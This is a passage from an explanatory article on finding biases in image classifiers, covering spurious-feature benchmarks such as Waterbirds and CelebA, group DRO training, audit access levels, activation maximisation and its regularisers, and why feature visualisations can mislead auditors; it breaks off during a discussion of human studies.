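# Gradient-free alternatives to activation maximisation for discovering biases in vision models

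## What a bias in an image classifier is, and what an auditor may look at

An image classifier is a model that takes an image and returns a score or probability for each of a fixed list of classes. Such models sort photographs, medical scans and faces. Most are neural networks trained on labelled examples, so their code does not show which features of an image the answer depends on. Activation maximisation is one way to find out. It finds or synthesises the input that makes a chosen part of the network respond most strongly. The usual version needs the model's weights and often produces images that are hard to interpret. Newer methods search over words, or over images made from words, and some need only the classifier's scores. Researchers use these newer methods mainly to discover biases.

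### A classifier that responds to the background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built what has become the standard example in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds and trained a network to classify the resulting images as waterbird or landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. The network classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

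For each image, this network computes thousands of intermediate numbers and returns two class scores, one for "waterbird" and one for "landbird". Each of these numbers, including the scores, is a unit. The bird's bill and feet are core features because they are part of the bird itself. The lake behind it is a spurious feature, something that tends to appear with waterbirds but isn't part of them. A slice is a subgroup of images that share an attribute, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the slice where it does worst.

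Some invented counts for 1,000 test images show how a high average can hide a failing slice:

| Slice | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Waterbird on water | 240 | 228 | 95% |
| Waterbird on land | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All images | 1,000 | 961 | 96.1% |

Waterbirds on land make up 2% of the images, so if the classifier got all twenty of them wrong, its average accuracy would still be 95.3%. The average also depends on each slice's share of the images. If the four slices were of equal size, the original classifier would score 78.5%. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird in their test set evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare slices had enough images to measure. To account for this different mixture, they weighted each slice's accuracy by its share of the training set, which gave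 the 97.3% average.

### Dependence and harm

A bias of a classifier is a systematic dependence of its output on an attribute that is not part of what the class means. Writers on auditing often define bias by its consequences instead. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, describe a systematic tendency that can produce different or poorer outcomes for particular people, groups or cases. The two definitions usually identify the same faults, but they can disagree. A classifier that responds only to water is biased under the first definition, yet it makes no mistakes on a test set where every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, make this objection to methods that look for biases only among a model's errors. Low accuracy on one slice of the data may also have a cause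 other than bias, such as blurred photographs.

A correlation in the training data is not enough to bias a classifier. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, give the example of a network that receives only greyscale images, which cannot use colour even if colour predicts the label perfectly. They argue that how far a network relies on a spurious feature depends on how often the feature accompanies the class, how easy the feature is to learn, and how hard the intended task is.

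Whether a feature is spurious depends on the class. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) found an internal unit that responds to mountains, which are spurious for the classes "ski" and "marmot" but core for "volcano" and "valley". They also point out that a spurious feature can be good evidence. For example, a flame bright enough to hide the matchstick is still a reason to think a matchstick is there. Calling a feature spurious is therefore a human judgement about what the class name means, which no measurement of the network can settle.

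### The test beds

Four datasets recur in the experiments on these methods.

*Waterbirds*, a dataset by Sagawa and colleagues, combines birds from a photographic collection of 200 species with backgrounds from a collection of scenes. The water backgrounds are oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forests. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land.

*CelebA* holds more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each labelled with forty yes-or-no attributes. The usual task is to tell blond hair from dark, with gender as the spurious attribute. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training produced an average accuracy of 94.8% but a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

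For *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) gathered 108,501 faces, mostly from the photo site Flickr, and balanced them over seven race groups. Three crowd workers judged the race, gender and age group of each face from its appearance, and a label was accepted if two of them agreed. If no two agreed, three other workers judged the image, and it was dropped if they also failed to agree. Kärkkäinen and Joo measure bias by how far a classifier's accuracy differs between groups.

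*Salient ImageNet* adds labels to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Singla and Feizi used a ResNet-50, a common image network, trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, because the units of such networks tend to correspond to things that people can recognise. For each class, they multiplied the average activation of each of the 2,048 units in the layer before the class scores by its weight in that class's score, and kept the five units with the largest products as the class's features. Five crowd workers then looked at the images that activated each unit most, with the regions responsible highlighted. A feature counted as spurious if most workers placed it on a separate object or in the background. In 232 classes, they judged 160 of 1,160 features spurious. Singla and colleagues later covered all 1,000 classes and found at least one spurious feature in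 357 of them.

Researchers know the biases in Waterbirds and CelebA beforehand, so these datasets test whether a method can recover a known bias. FairFace has no planted correlation, so there is no known bias to check a method's findings against. The labels of Salient ImageNet describe the units of one network, and another classifier may depend on other features. Singla and Feizi add that their procedure may miss signals such as gender or race, which have no definite place in the image for a heatmap to highlight.

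Success on one of these benchmarks may also not carry over to others. Bell and colleagues checked whether such benchmarks expose a failing group, separate good methods from bad, and agree with benchmarks of similar difficulty. Waterbirds and CelebA passed all three checks, but the scores of bias-removal methods on the two were only mildly correlated, and the best method on Waterbirds came second to last on NICO++, another image benchmark. *SpurLens* (2025) also raises the possibility that a model not trained on Waterbirds' pasted birds may fail on them because the composite looks odd, whatever the background.

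### Training for the worst group

Once someone has named a bias, the usual remedy is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Let L<sub>g</sub>(θ) be the average loss, a measure of error, of a network with weights θ on group g, and let p<sub>g</sub> be that group's share of the training set. The two training goals are then:

- ordinary training: choose θ to minimise the sum of p<sub>g</sub> L<sub>g</sub>(θ) over all groups;
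- group DRO: choose θ to minimise the largest L<sub>g</sub>(θ).

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight. At each step it draws an example, raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and updates the network in proportion to the group's new weight. Groups with high losses therefore come to dominate the training.

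This was not enough on its own, because a large network can fit every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The worst group's training loss is then already close to zero, so group DRO has nothing left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues had to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly, for instance with a strong penalty on large weights. They improved the results a little more by adding to each group's loss a term that is larger for small groups, since a network generalises less well from few examples.

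| Training | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual penalty | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, usual penalty | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty and group-size term | 93.7% | 90.5% | 93.4% | 87.8% |

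Group DRO requires a group label for each training image, and bias-discovery methods can help supply these labels. They return descriptors, which are words or short phrases for what the classifier responds to. Researchers can use the descriptors to sort the training images into groups, retrain with group DRO and report the worst-group accuracy as a score for the descriptors. However, a descriptor can score well without naming the attribute that the classifier depends on. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the attribute "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes. The retrained network still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% with the right attribute and 37.8% with ordinary training.

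### Gradient-free, data-free, black-box

Descriptions of these methods often conflate the terms gradient-free, data-free and black-box. A gradient is the list of rates at which a score changes when each input number changes slightly, and computing it requires the model's weights. A method is *gradient-free* if it uses only the scores a model returns, not its gradients. It is *data-free* if it uses none of the classifier's training or test images. An auditor with *black-box* access can only submit images and read the output scores.

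Black-box access rules out gradients, but a developer who holds the weights may also prefer a gradient-free search. Black-box and gradient-free methods need not be data-free, because an outsider can submit photographs from the public dataset on which the classifier was trained. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) is data-free but computes gradients through the classifier, so it needs the weights. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) searches without weights, gradients or the classifier's training images. These restrictions apply only to the search, and the researchers return to the training images and retrain to test the descriptors.

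*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the kinds of access in the table below. The last column draws on *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026).

| Access | Output scores | Weights and gradients | Training images | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | yes | no | no | outside researchers, civil society, users |
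| Grey-box | yes | no, but perhaps some internal activations | no | trusted third-party auditors, some regulators |
| White-box | yes | yes | not by itself | the developer's own teams, some regulators |
| Outside-the-box | not by itself | not by itself | yes, if the developer shares them | the developer's own teams |

Outsiders rarely get more access than the first row describes. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third-party access to the most advanced AI systems is at the developer's discretion and often limited to black-box queries.

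Sources differ on where black-box access ends and grey-box access begins. Casper and colleagues count the probabilities from which a model samples its output as grey-box information, while UNBOX treats a classifier's output probabilities as part of black-box access. A service that returns only the winning label gives a search very little information, because the search can't detect that an image has raised the score for "waterbird" from 1% to 20% if another label still scores higher.

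Casper and colleagues' more basic objection to black-box audits is that evaluators cannot try every possible input, so the results depend on which ones they choose. An auditor who never submits an image of a waterbird on land will not find the fault in the bird classifier. Much of the work on gradient-free methods goes into choosing inputs well, which the methods rely on other models to do.

### The models that do the searching

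A text-to-image diffusion model produces an image from a written prompt. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design that underlies the widely used Stable Diffusion. During training, an encoder compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers, the training procedure adds random noise to this grid, and a network learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, removes the predicted noise step by step, and decodes the result to full size. The model represents the prompt as a list of vectors, and at every step a mechanism called cross-attention lets each region of the image use the words most relevant to it. Because the starting noise is random, one prompt yields many different images with different classifier scores, so a single high score is weak evidence about the prompt.

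A large language model continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, and further training on instructions and answers lets it carry out written requests. In bias discovery, it proposes phrases to test, or rewrites a prompt after receiving a description of how the last one scored. A text-only model never receives the image. If it suggests "water" for a waterbird classifier, the idea may come entirely from its training text, and only the classifier's scores can show whether the guess is right.

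A vision-language model takes images and text as input and returns text. LLaVA, an openly available one, can write a caption for a photograph or list what it contains. The methods use such models to describe high-scoring images in words that someone can count and compare. A caption that leaves out the background would omit the feature that matters in the bird example.

CLIP also connects images with text, but it returns a number that measures how similar they are. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each encoder turns its input into a vector. Within each batch, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. CLIP can then classify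 an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. It matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet without training on any of the 1.28 million images used to train that network. Researchers use CLIP to label photographs by attribute, for example to separate birds on land from birds on water. But CLIP has its own biases. Singla and colleagues compared 42 ImageNet models and found versions of CLIP highly susceptible to spurious features. A group that CLIP labels "waterbirds on land" may therefore contain errors caused by CLIP's own reliance on the background.

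## How activation maximisation works

Activation maximisation treats the question of what a unit responds to as an optimisation problem. Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and let f(x) be the unit's response to it. Let R(x) be a penalty that is larger for images that look less natural. The aim is to find

x* = argmax<sub>x</sub> [f(x) − R(x)],

the image with the largest response after subtracting the penalty. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) state the problem in this form. Training a classifier adjusts its weights to suit a fixed set of images. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

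The unit may be an internal neuron, a channel (the neurons that apply one filter across the whole image) or a class output. For a class, researchers usually maximise the logit, which is the raw score before softmax converts all the scores into probabilities. They prefer the logit because a search can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other classes' scores, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explain in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. But an image with a high logit may not show what separates a class from similar ones. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) maximised the logits for Indian and African elephants and got almost indistinguishable images. In a preliminary test, maximising the probabilities gave distinct patterns, but the researchers could not fully interpret them.

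### Gradient ascent on two pixels

The usual way to find x* is gradient ascent:

1. Start from an image of random noise or plain grey.
2. Run the classifier on the image and record f(x).
3. Work backwards through the layers to compute the gradient of f with respect to the pixels.
4. Subtract the gradient of R, multiply the result by a small step size, and add it to the image.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, or until the response stops rising.

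Suppose an image has two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, where 0 means average brightness and negative values are darker. The unit's response is f(x) = 4x₁ − 2x₂, so its gradient is always (4, −2). The search starts from the noise image (0.4, 0.2) with a step size of 0.25, and R(x) = x₁² + x₂² penalises large values. The penalty's gradient at the start is (0.8, 0.4), and subtracting it from the response's gradient leaves (3.2, −2.4). Multiplying by the step size gives a change of (0.8, −0.6), so the new image is (1.2, −0.4) and the response rises from 1.2 to 5.6.

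The table shows this search and two others, one with no penalty and one that also penalises the difference between the pixels, (x₁ − x₂)².

| Step | No penalty | f | Size penalty | f | Size and difference penalties | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.40, 0.20) | 1.20 | (0.40, 0.20) | 1.20 | (0.40, 0.20) | 1.20 |
| 1 | (1.40, −0.30) | 6.20 | (1.20, −0.40) | 5.60 | (1.10, −0.30) | 5.00 |
| 2 | (2.40, −0.80) | 11.20 | (1.60, −0.70) | 7.80 | (0.85, 0.05) | 3.30 |
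| 3 | (3.40, −1.30) | 16.20 | (1.80, −0.85) | 8.90 | (1.03, −0.08) | 4.25 |
| 4 | (4.40, −1.80) | 21.20 | (1.90, −0.93) | 9.45 | (0.96, 0.01) | 3.83 |
| Limit | none | none | (2, −1) | 10 | (1, 0) | 4 |

Without a penalty, the pixel values grow indefinitely. With the size penalty, they settle at (2, −1), a scaled copy of the unit's weights. Adding the second penalty moves them to (1, 0), which reduces the contrast between the pixels from 3 to 1. The unit is the same in all three searches, so the resulting images differ only because of the choice of R.

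In a deep network, f is not linear, so the gradient changes at every step. The search may stop at a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve. Different starting noise can therefore lead to different images.

### Why unconstrained ascent produces fine patterns

On a full-size image, ascent without a penalty mostly produces noise and high-frequency patterns, in which brightness alternates over short distances. The classifier still responds strongly to them. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), direct ascent quickly produced unrecognisable images that a network classified with over 99.99% confidence.

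Yosinski and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so filters for fine stripes respond weakly. Among the first-layer edge filters they measured, the five coarsest had an average activation of 90 and the five finest only 5.4. The next layer needs larger weights on the weak signals to make use of both. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so fine detail changes most. The two-pixel unit's response, (x₁ + x₂) + 3(x₁ − x₂), likewise gives contrast three times the weight of shared brightness.

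The network's architecture also contributes to the noise. Many networks move their filters two pixels at a time or pool neighbouring values into one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) show in *Feature Visualization* that both operations create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though they add that the causes of the noise are not fully understood. Training does little to prevent this. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) point out in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* that a classifier's behaviour is essentially unspecified outside the kind of images it was trained on.

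### Penalties, random shifts and Fourier coordinates

The simplest remedy is to penalise the image's norm, its overall size as a list of numbers. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the sum of squared pixel values from the score being maximised. Yosinski and colleagues instead multiplied the image by a number slightly below 1 after each step. Both methods stop a few extreme pixels from dominating, but fine patterns can survive, as the contrast in (2, −1) shows.

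Blurring the image every few steps removes fine patterns before they build up. Mahendran and Vedaldi instead penalised total variation, a measure of the differences between neighbouring pixels, much as the third search in the table does. Both methods also weaken real edges.

Yosinski and colleagues also set pixels to zero if they had small values or contributed little to the response, estimating each contribution as the pixel's value times its gradient. This leaves the main object on a plain background. One of their four chosen settings removes the 90% of pixels that contribute least. This is risky for finding biases, because it may also remove a background that has a weak but real influence.

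Jitter randomly shifts the image by a few pixels before each step. A fine pattern that excites the unit only in one exact position loses its effect after a shift, while a larger shape mostly keeps it. Random rotation and rescaling work the same way. For the "tree frog" output of one network, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter produced larger and crisper structures. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The search may still fill the image with copies of one object. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes how to reduce the copies by concentrating changes to the image near its centre.

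Any image is a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and Fourier parameterisation lets the search adjust these waves instead of the pixels. Olah and colleagues scale the waves to have equal energy, which slows the growth of fine ones, and also remove the correlations between colours. In the two-pixel example, let x₁ = u + v/3 and x₂ = u − v/3, where u is the shared brightness and v controls the contrast. The response becomes 2u + 2v. With no penalty and the same step size, the first step now leads from (0.4, 0.2) to (1.07, 0.53) instead of (1.40, −0.30). The response still rises, but the second pixel now gets brighter instead of darker. The best possible images stay the same, although the search may reach a different local maximum. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also favours more natural images.

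Researchers often choose these settings by eye. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations and kept four that gave recognisable images and complemented each other. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) describes regularisation, the general name for such constraints, as an interpretation that comes before the viewer's own. Regularisation removes patterns that mean nothing to people, even if the network responds to them.

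### A learned generator

Simple penalties capture only a few properties of photographs. Nguyen and colleagues replaced most of them with a generator, here a network that turns a code (a list of numbers) into an image. Earlier researchers had trained it to rebuild photographs from the internal activations of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. Its training rewarded images that resembled the original photograph, produced similar activations and could pass for real in the judgement of another network. The search then adjusts the code y:

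y* = argmax<sub>y</sub> [f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖],

where G(y) is the generated image, ‖y‖ is the size of the code and λ is 0.005. At each step, the gradient passes from the unit back through the classifier to the image, and from there through the generator to the code. The weights of both networks stay fixed. Nguyen and colleagues also limited each number in the code to a range based on its values for real photographs.

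The images looked much more realistic than earlier ones, but some of that realism could have come from the generator. To check, Nguyen and colleagues trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 classes of altered images. They altered the images by shuffling quarters of each image for the first classifier, swapping the colour channels for the second, and blurring for the third. Images generated for the altered classes with the same generator had cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal. The generator therefore does not impose normal layout, colour and sharpness on every image.

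This experiment did not test whether the generator adds misleading context. A generator trained on photographs of lawn mowers on grass might add grass whether or not the classifier depends on it.

Another experiment showed how the images reflect the composition of the training set. For "school bus", the method often failed to show a whole bus in a standard view, and only 2% of the training images for that class showed one. When Nguyen and colleagues moved those images into a separate class and trained a new classifier, the new class yielded complete buses with wheels and windows.

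The method produced worse images for classifiers whose architecture differed more from CaffeNet's, and it rendered faces poorly. Nguyen and colleagues also found no correlation between how strongly a unit responded and how recognisable its image was. They chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, so the published images are not necessarily the ones that activate the units most.

### History, 2009 to 2017

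Similar methods existed for early neural networks, but the name "activation maximisation" comes from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They studied networks trained on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. After each step, they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training examples instead of subtracting a penalty. They were surprised that, for a given unit, most of the nine random starting images led to roughly the same pattern.

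In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied activation maximisation to a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Much of the later work was about making the images easier to recognise. Mahendran and Vedaldi proposed restricting the search to natural-looking images and used total variation as a rough measure of naturalness. In 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka introduced jitter in *Inceptionism*, and Yosinski and colleagues combined several regularisers. Nguyen and colleagues followed in 2016 with a learned generator.

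In 2017, Olah and colleagues combined random transformations with Fourier parameterisation. They also produced several images for each unit and rewarded differences between them, because a single image may show only one of the things that excite the unit. They place the methods on a scale from weak regularisation, which gives noisy images with few misleading correlations, to strong regularisation, which gives realistic images that may include things that merely tend to appear alongside the cause of the response.

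### Work since 2025

Newer classifiers are harder to visualise with these methods. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) addresses this with a method that still follows gradients but no longer maximises the response. To visualise a class, it records each channel's activations in several layers for random photographs of that class. It then adjusts an image until its sorted activations match those of the photographs. Ordinary gradient ascent can raise a score by repeating a pattern many times. Matching the activations reduces this, because repetition would produce more high activations than the photographs do.

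*VITAL* compared its method with plain Fourier ascent and with MACO, a 2023 method that fixes the strengths of the waves to match those of a typical image and adjusts only their positions. The table shows how often CLIP assigned the images to the right ImageNet class. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network, a type that uses small local filters. The two ViT models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let each patch use information from all the others.

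| Classifier | Fourier ascent | MACO | VITAL | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L/32 | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

In a study with 58 participants, people's own descriptions of the *VITAL* images were also closer to the true class names.

These results show that people and CLIP can recognise the class in the images, but not that the images show what the classifier depends on. *VITAL*'s use of reference photographs makes it less useful for finding biases. If nearly all photographs of waterbirds include water, matching their activations will tend to put water in the image even if water doesn't affect the "waterbird" score. Görgün and colleagues discuss a similar problem for internal units, where the image for a unit that responds to a bird's beak may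 also include grass. They reduce the problem by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, but they report this for class outputs only in a supplementary experiment.

In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied Fourier ascent to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. All four produced red-and-black spots for "ladybug", but the transformer's images were more diffuse and harder to interpret. Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that its architecture and size may both contribute. Their comparison cannot separate the two effects, because the transformer had 86 million parameters and the largest convolutional network had about 26 million.

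Some researchers have gone back to real images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as features, only a few of which are active at a time. Early-layer features often responded to only a few patches of an image, so the researchers displayed the real patches that activated each feature most.

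Activation maximisation can also visualise a concept vector, a direction in the space of a network's activations that represents a concept such as "car". In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) recorded a ResNet-50's activations for 50 images with a given concept and 50 without, then trained a linear classifier, or probe, to separate them. The probe's weights form the concept vector v. The search maximises a(x) · v / ‖a(x)‖, where a(x) is the list of activations for image x. This value is largest when the activations point in the direction of v. The resulting images for "car" included roads, those for "boat" included water, and those for "horse" included grass or hay. Probes trained with outlines of the objects produced images with less background.

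A separate test supports this result. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained new probes whose positive examples were images that the original probes had wrongly classified as containing the concept. Across 148 concepts, the new probes detected the real concept with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the originals. Probes can therefore detect a concept almost as well by learning features that merely accompany it. This bias is in the probes, perhaps because of their small training sets, and does not show that the ResNet-50's own class scores depend on roads or water.

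### Reading a bias from an image

In the best-known example of a bias found this way, Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images for the dumbbell class, and the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass gets a high "lawn mower" score, the grass may or may not have contributed to it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that grass in a synthetic image is better evidence that grass raises the score, because the search did not start from a photograph. They also followed a network through training. Early images for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean, and the clothing appeared only after about 300,000 training steps. The argument is weaker if the generator tends to add grass or ocean regardless of what the network responds to.

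The viewer has to recognise the distorted shape as an arm and decide that an arm is not part of what "dumbbell" means. Even a clear image can suggest the wrong feature. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose image showed two eyes and downward curves, as if it responded to the tops of dogs' heads. Further images for the same unit had no eyes, which suggested that it responded mainly to fur texture. Real photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon similar in colour and texture to the fur.

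The dumbbell image also does not show how far the score would fall without the arm, or how often the classifier would then choose the wrong class. To measure this bias, an auditor would have to submit photographs of dumbbells with and without arms. Until then, the viewer is assuming that the network processes the synthetic image much as it processes photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) challenges this assumption.

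## Why the images it produces can mislead

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a network processes synthetic images as it does photographs by comparing the activations each kind produces. They also proved, more generally, that knowing which image excites a unit most does not guarantee anything about how the unit responds to other images.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

Photographs of cats share features such as ears and paws, so they activate many of the same units. If a synthetic cat image shows how the network processes cats, it should activate those units too. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet, using the visualisation method of Olah and colleagues. They visualised class outputs because the class name specifies what each of these units should respond to.

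1. Pick ten classes at random and generate ten synthetic images for each.
2. Run these images and ordinary photographs through the network and record the activations in every layer, leaving out photographs that the network misclassifies.
3. For a pair of images, rank a layer's activations by size in each image and compute the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.
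4. Average this correlation over pairs of photographs from the same class (c), pairs of photographs from different classes (d), and pairs of one photograph and one synthetic image of the same class (s).
5. Rescale the result as (s − d) / (c − d).

A scaled value of 1 means the synthetic image resembles a photograph of its class as closely as another photograph of that class does. A value of 0 means it is no closer than a photograph of a different class. If c were 0.40, d 0.20 and s 0.22, the scaled similarity would be 0.1.

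The scaled similarity stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, which means that a synthetic cat image was about as unlike a photograph of a cat there as a photograph of an aeroplane was. It rose only in the last third. Two other measures gave the same result. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a visualisation need not reproduce the exact edges and colours of a photograph, but the mismatch extended into the middle of the network, where units respond to more complex patterns. The rise near the end is weaker evidence of a match than it seems, because the search drives up the final output.

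Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would fail this check by recomputing c and d with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 contains newer photographs of the same classes, and NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Even in NINCO, two photographs of the same class were more alike than a synthetic image and a photograph were, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore does not explain the mismatch, although synthetic images may be further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

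The experiment covered one network and one visualisation method, so other combinations could do better. Even an image that passes the check can mislead, however. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs all show cows on grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass, but a viewer could easily conclude that the unit responds to cows. This error is especially serious for someone looking for biases, because the image looks right and hides the spurious feature.

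Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its outputs for photographs barely change.

### What the highest and lowest responses leave open

The check does not rule out a better visualisation method, but the theorem of Geirhos and colleagues applies even to a perfect one. Let f(x) be a unit's response to image x, and suppose that the method finds the image x<sub>max</sub> with the highest response, f<sub>max</sub>, and the image x<sub>min</sub> with the lowest, f<sub>min</sub>. A decoder is any rule that turns these four items into a prediction for every other image. A person who studies the images and then guesses is also a decoder.

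One simple decoder always predicts the midpoint, (f<sub>max</sub> + f<sub>min</sub>) / 2, whatever the images, so its error never exceeds half the range, (f<sub>max</sub> − f<sub>min</sub>) / 2. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no decoder can guarantee a smaller error. For every decoder and every unit f, there is another possible unit f′ with the same four items for which the decoder's prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

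The proof constructs two simple functions. Here is a version with two invented units. The horizontal axis is the share of the background covered by water, and the vertical axis is the response. An asterisk marks a point that both units share.

```
1.0 |                    B   B   B   B   B   *
0.8 |                B                   A
0.6 |            B                   A
0.4 |        B                   A
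0.2 |    B                   A
0.0 |*   A   A   A   A   A
    +-----------------------------------------
     0                   0.5                 1
```

Both units have a minimum of 0 when the background has no water (x = 0) and a maximum of 1 when it is all water (x = 1), so a perfect visualisation returns the same two images for both. When water covers half the background, unit A's response is 0 and unit B's is 1, so any single prediction for that image is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Slightly tilting the flat parts of the response curves makes each maximum and minimum unique but barely changes the gap between the units. An auditor who sees only water in the best image for "waterbird" therefore can't tell whether a small pond would raise the score a lot or not at all.

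Knowing more about the unit helps surprisingly little. In the table, an affine function is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and a piecewise affine function joins several of these together. A monotonic function never falls, or never rises, as its inputs increase. The graph of a convex function never rises above the straight line between any two of its points.

| What the viewer already knows about the unit | Can the viewer predict its response, even roughly? | Can the viewer tell whether the response is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
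|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no |
| It belongs to a neural network | no | no |
| It belongs to a network trained to minimise average error | no | no |
| It has a known limit on its steepness | no | only if the limit is low |
| It is piecewise affine | no | no |
| It is monotonic | no | no |
| It is convex | no | no |
| It is affine, with several inputs | no | no |
| It is affine, with one input | yes | yes |
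| It is constant | yes | yes |

For convex functions the unavoidable error falls from half the range to a quarter.

The images that minimise and maximise a unit can fail to predict its other responses even when the unit is affine, which is about as simple as a unit can be. Take two pixels with values between 0 and 1, and compare 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂) with 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂). Both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but their responses to the image (1, 1) are 0.9 and 0.1. The pixel limits push every maximum into a corner, so the best image doesn't show how large each weight is. With a penalty on size instead of hard limits, the best image can be a scaled copy of the weights, as in the two-pixel search in the previous section. Geirhos and colleagues accept that regularisation can make prediction reliable in this special case, but deep networks are not affine, so the exception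 does not help with them.

Here, a visualisation is "reliable" for a class of functions if some decoder predicts every function in that class correctly on every input. A "no" in the table means that no decoder can do this. A viewer may well still guess right about a particular unit, but cannot tell from the visualisation whether the guess is right. Ordinary training may also rarely produce the functions that cause trouble. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, though they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, not contrived ones that training would never reach.

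The proof does not depend on how the search finds the maximum. The argument also extends to several high points at once, so it applies to a unit's ten most activating photographs and to any other method that returns only high-scoring inputs, including prompts.

### How well people predict a unit's response

Since the theorem concerns guarantees, only experiments can show how much the images help in practice. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) reports the first such test on units inside a network. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of Inception-V1 and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic or the ImageNet photographs with the most extreme activations. The researchers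 had included the photographs only as a baseline.

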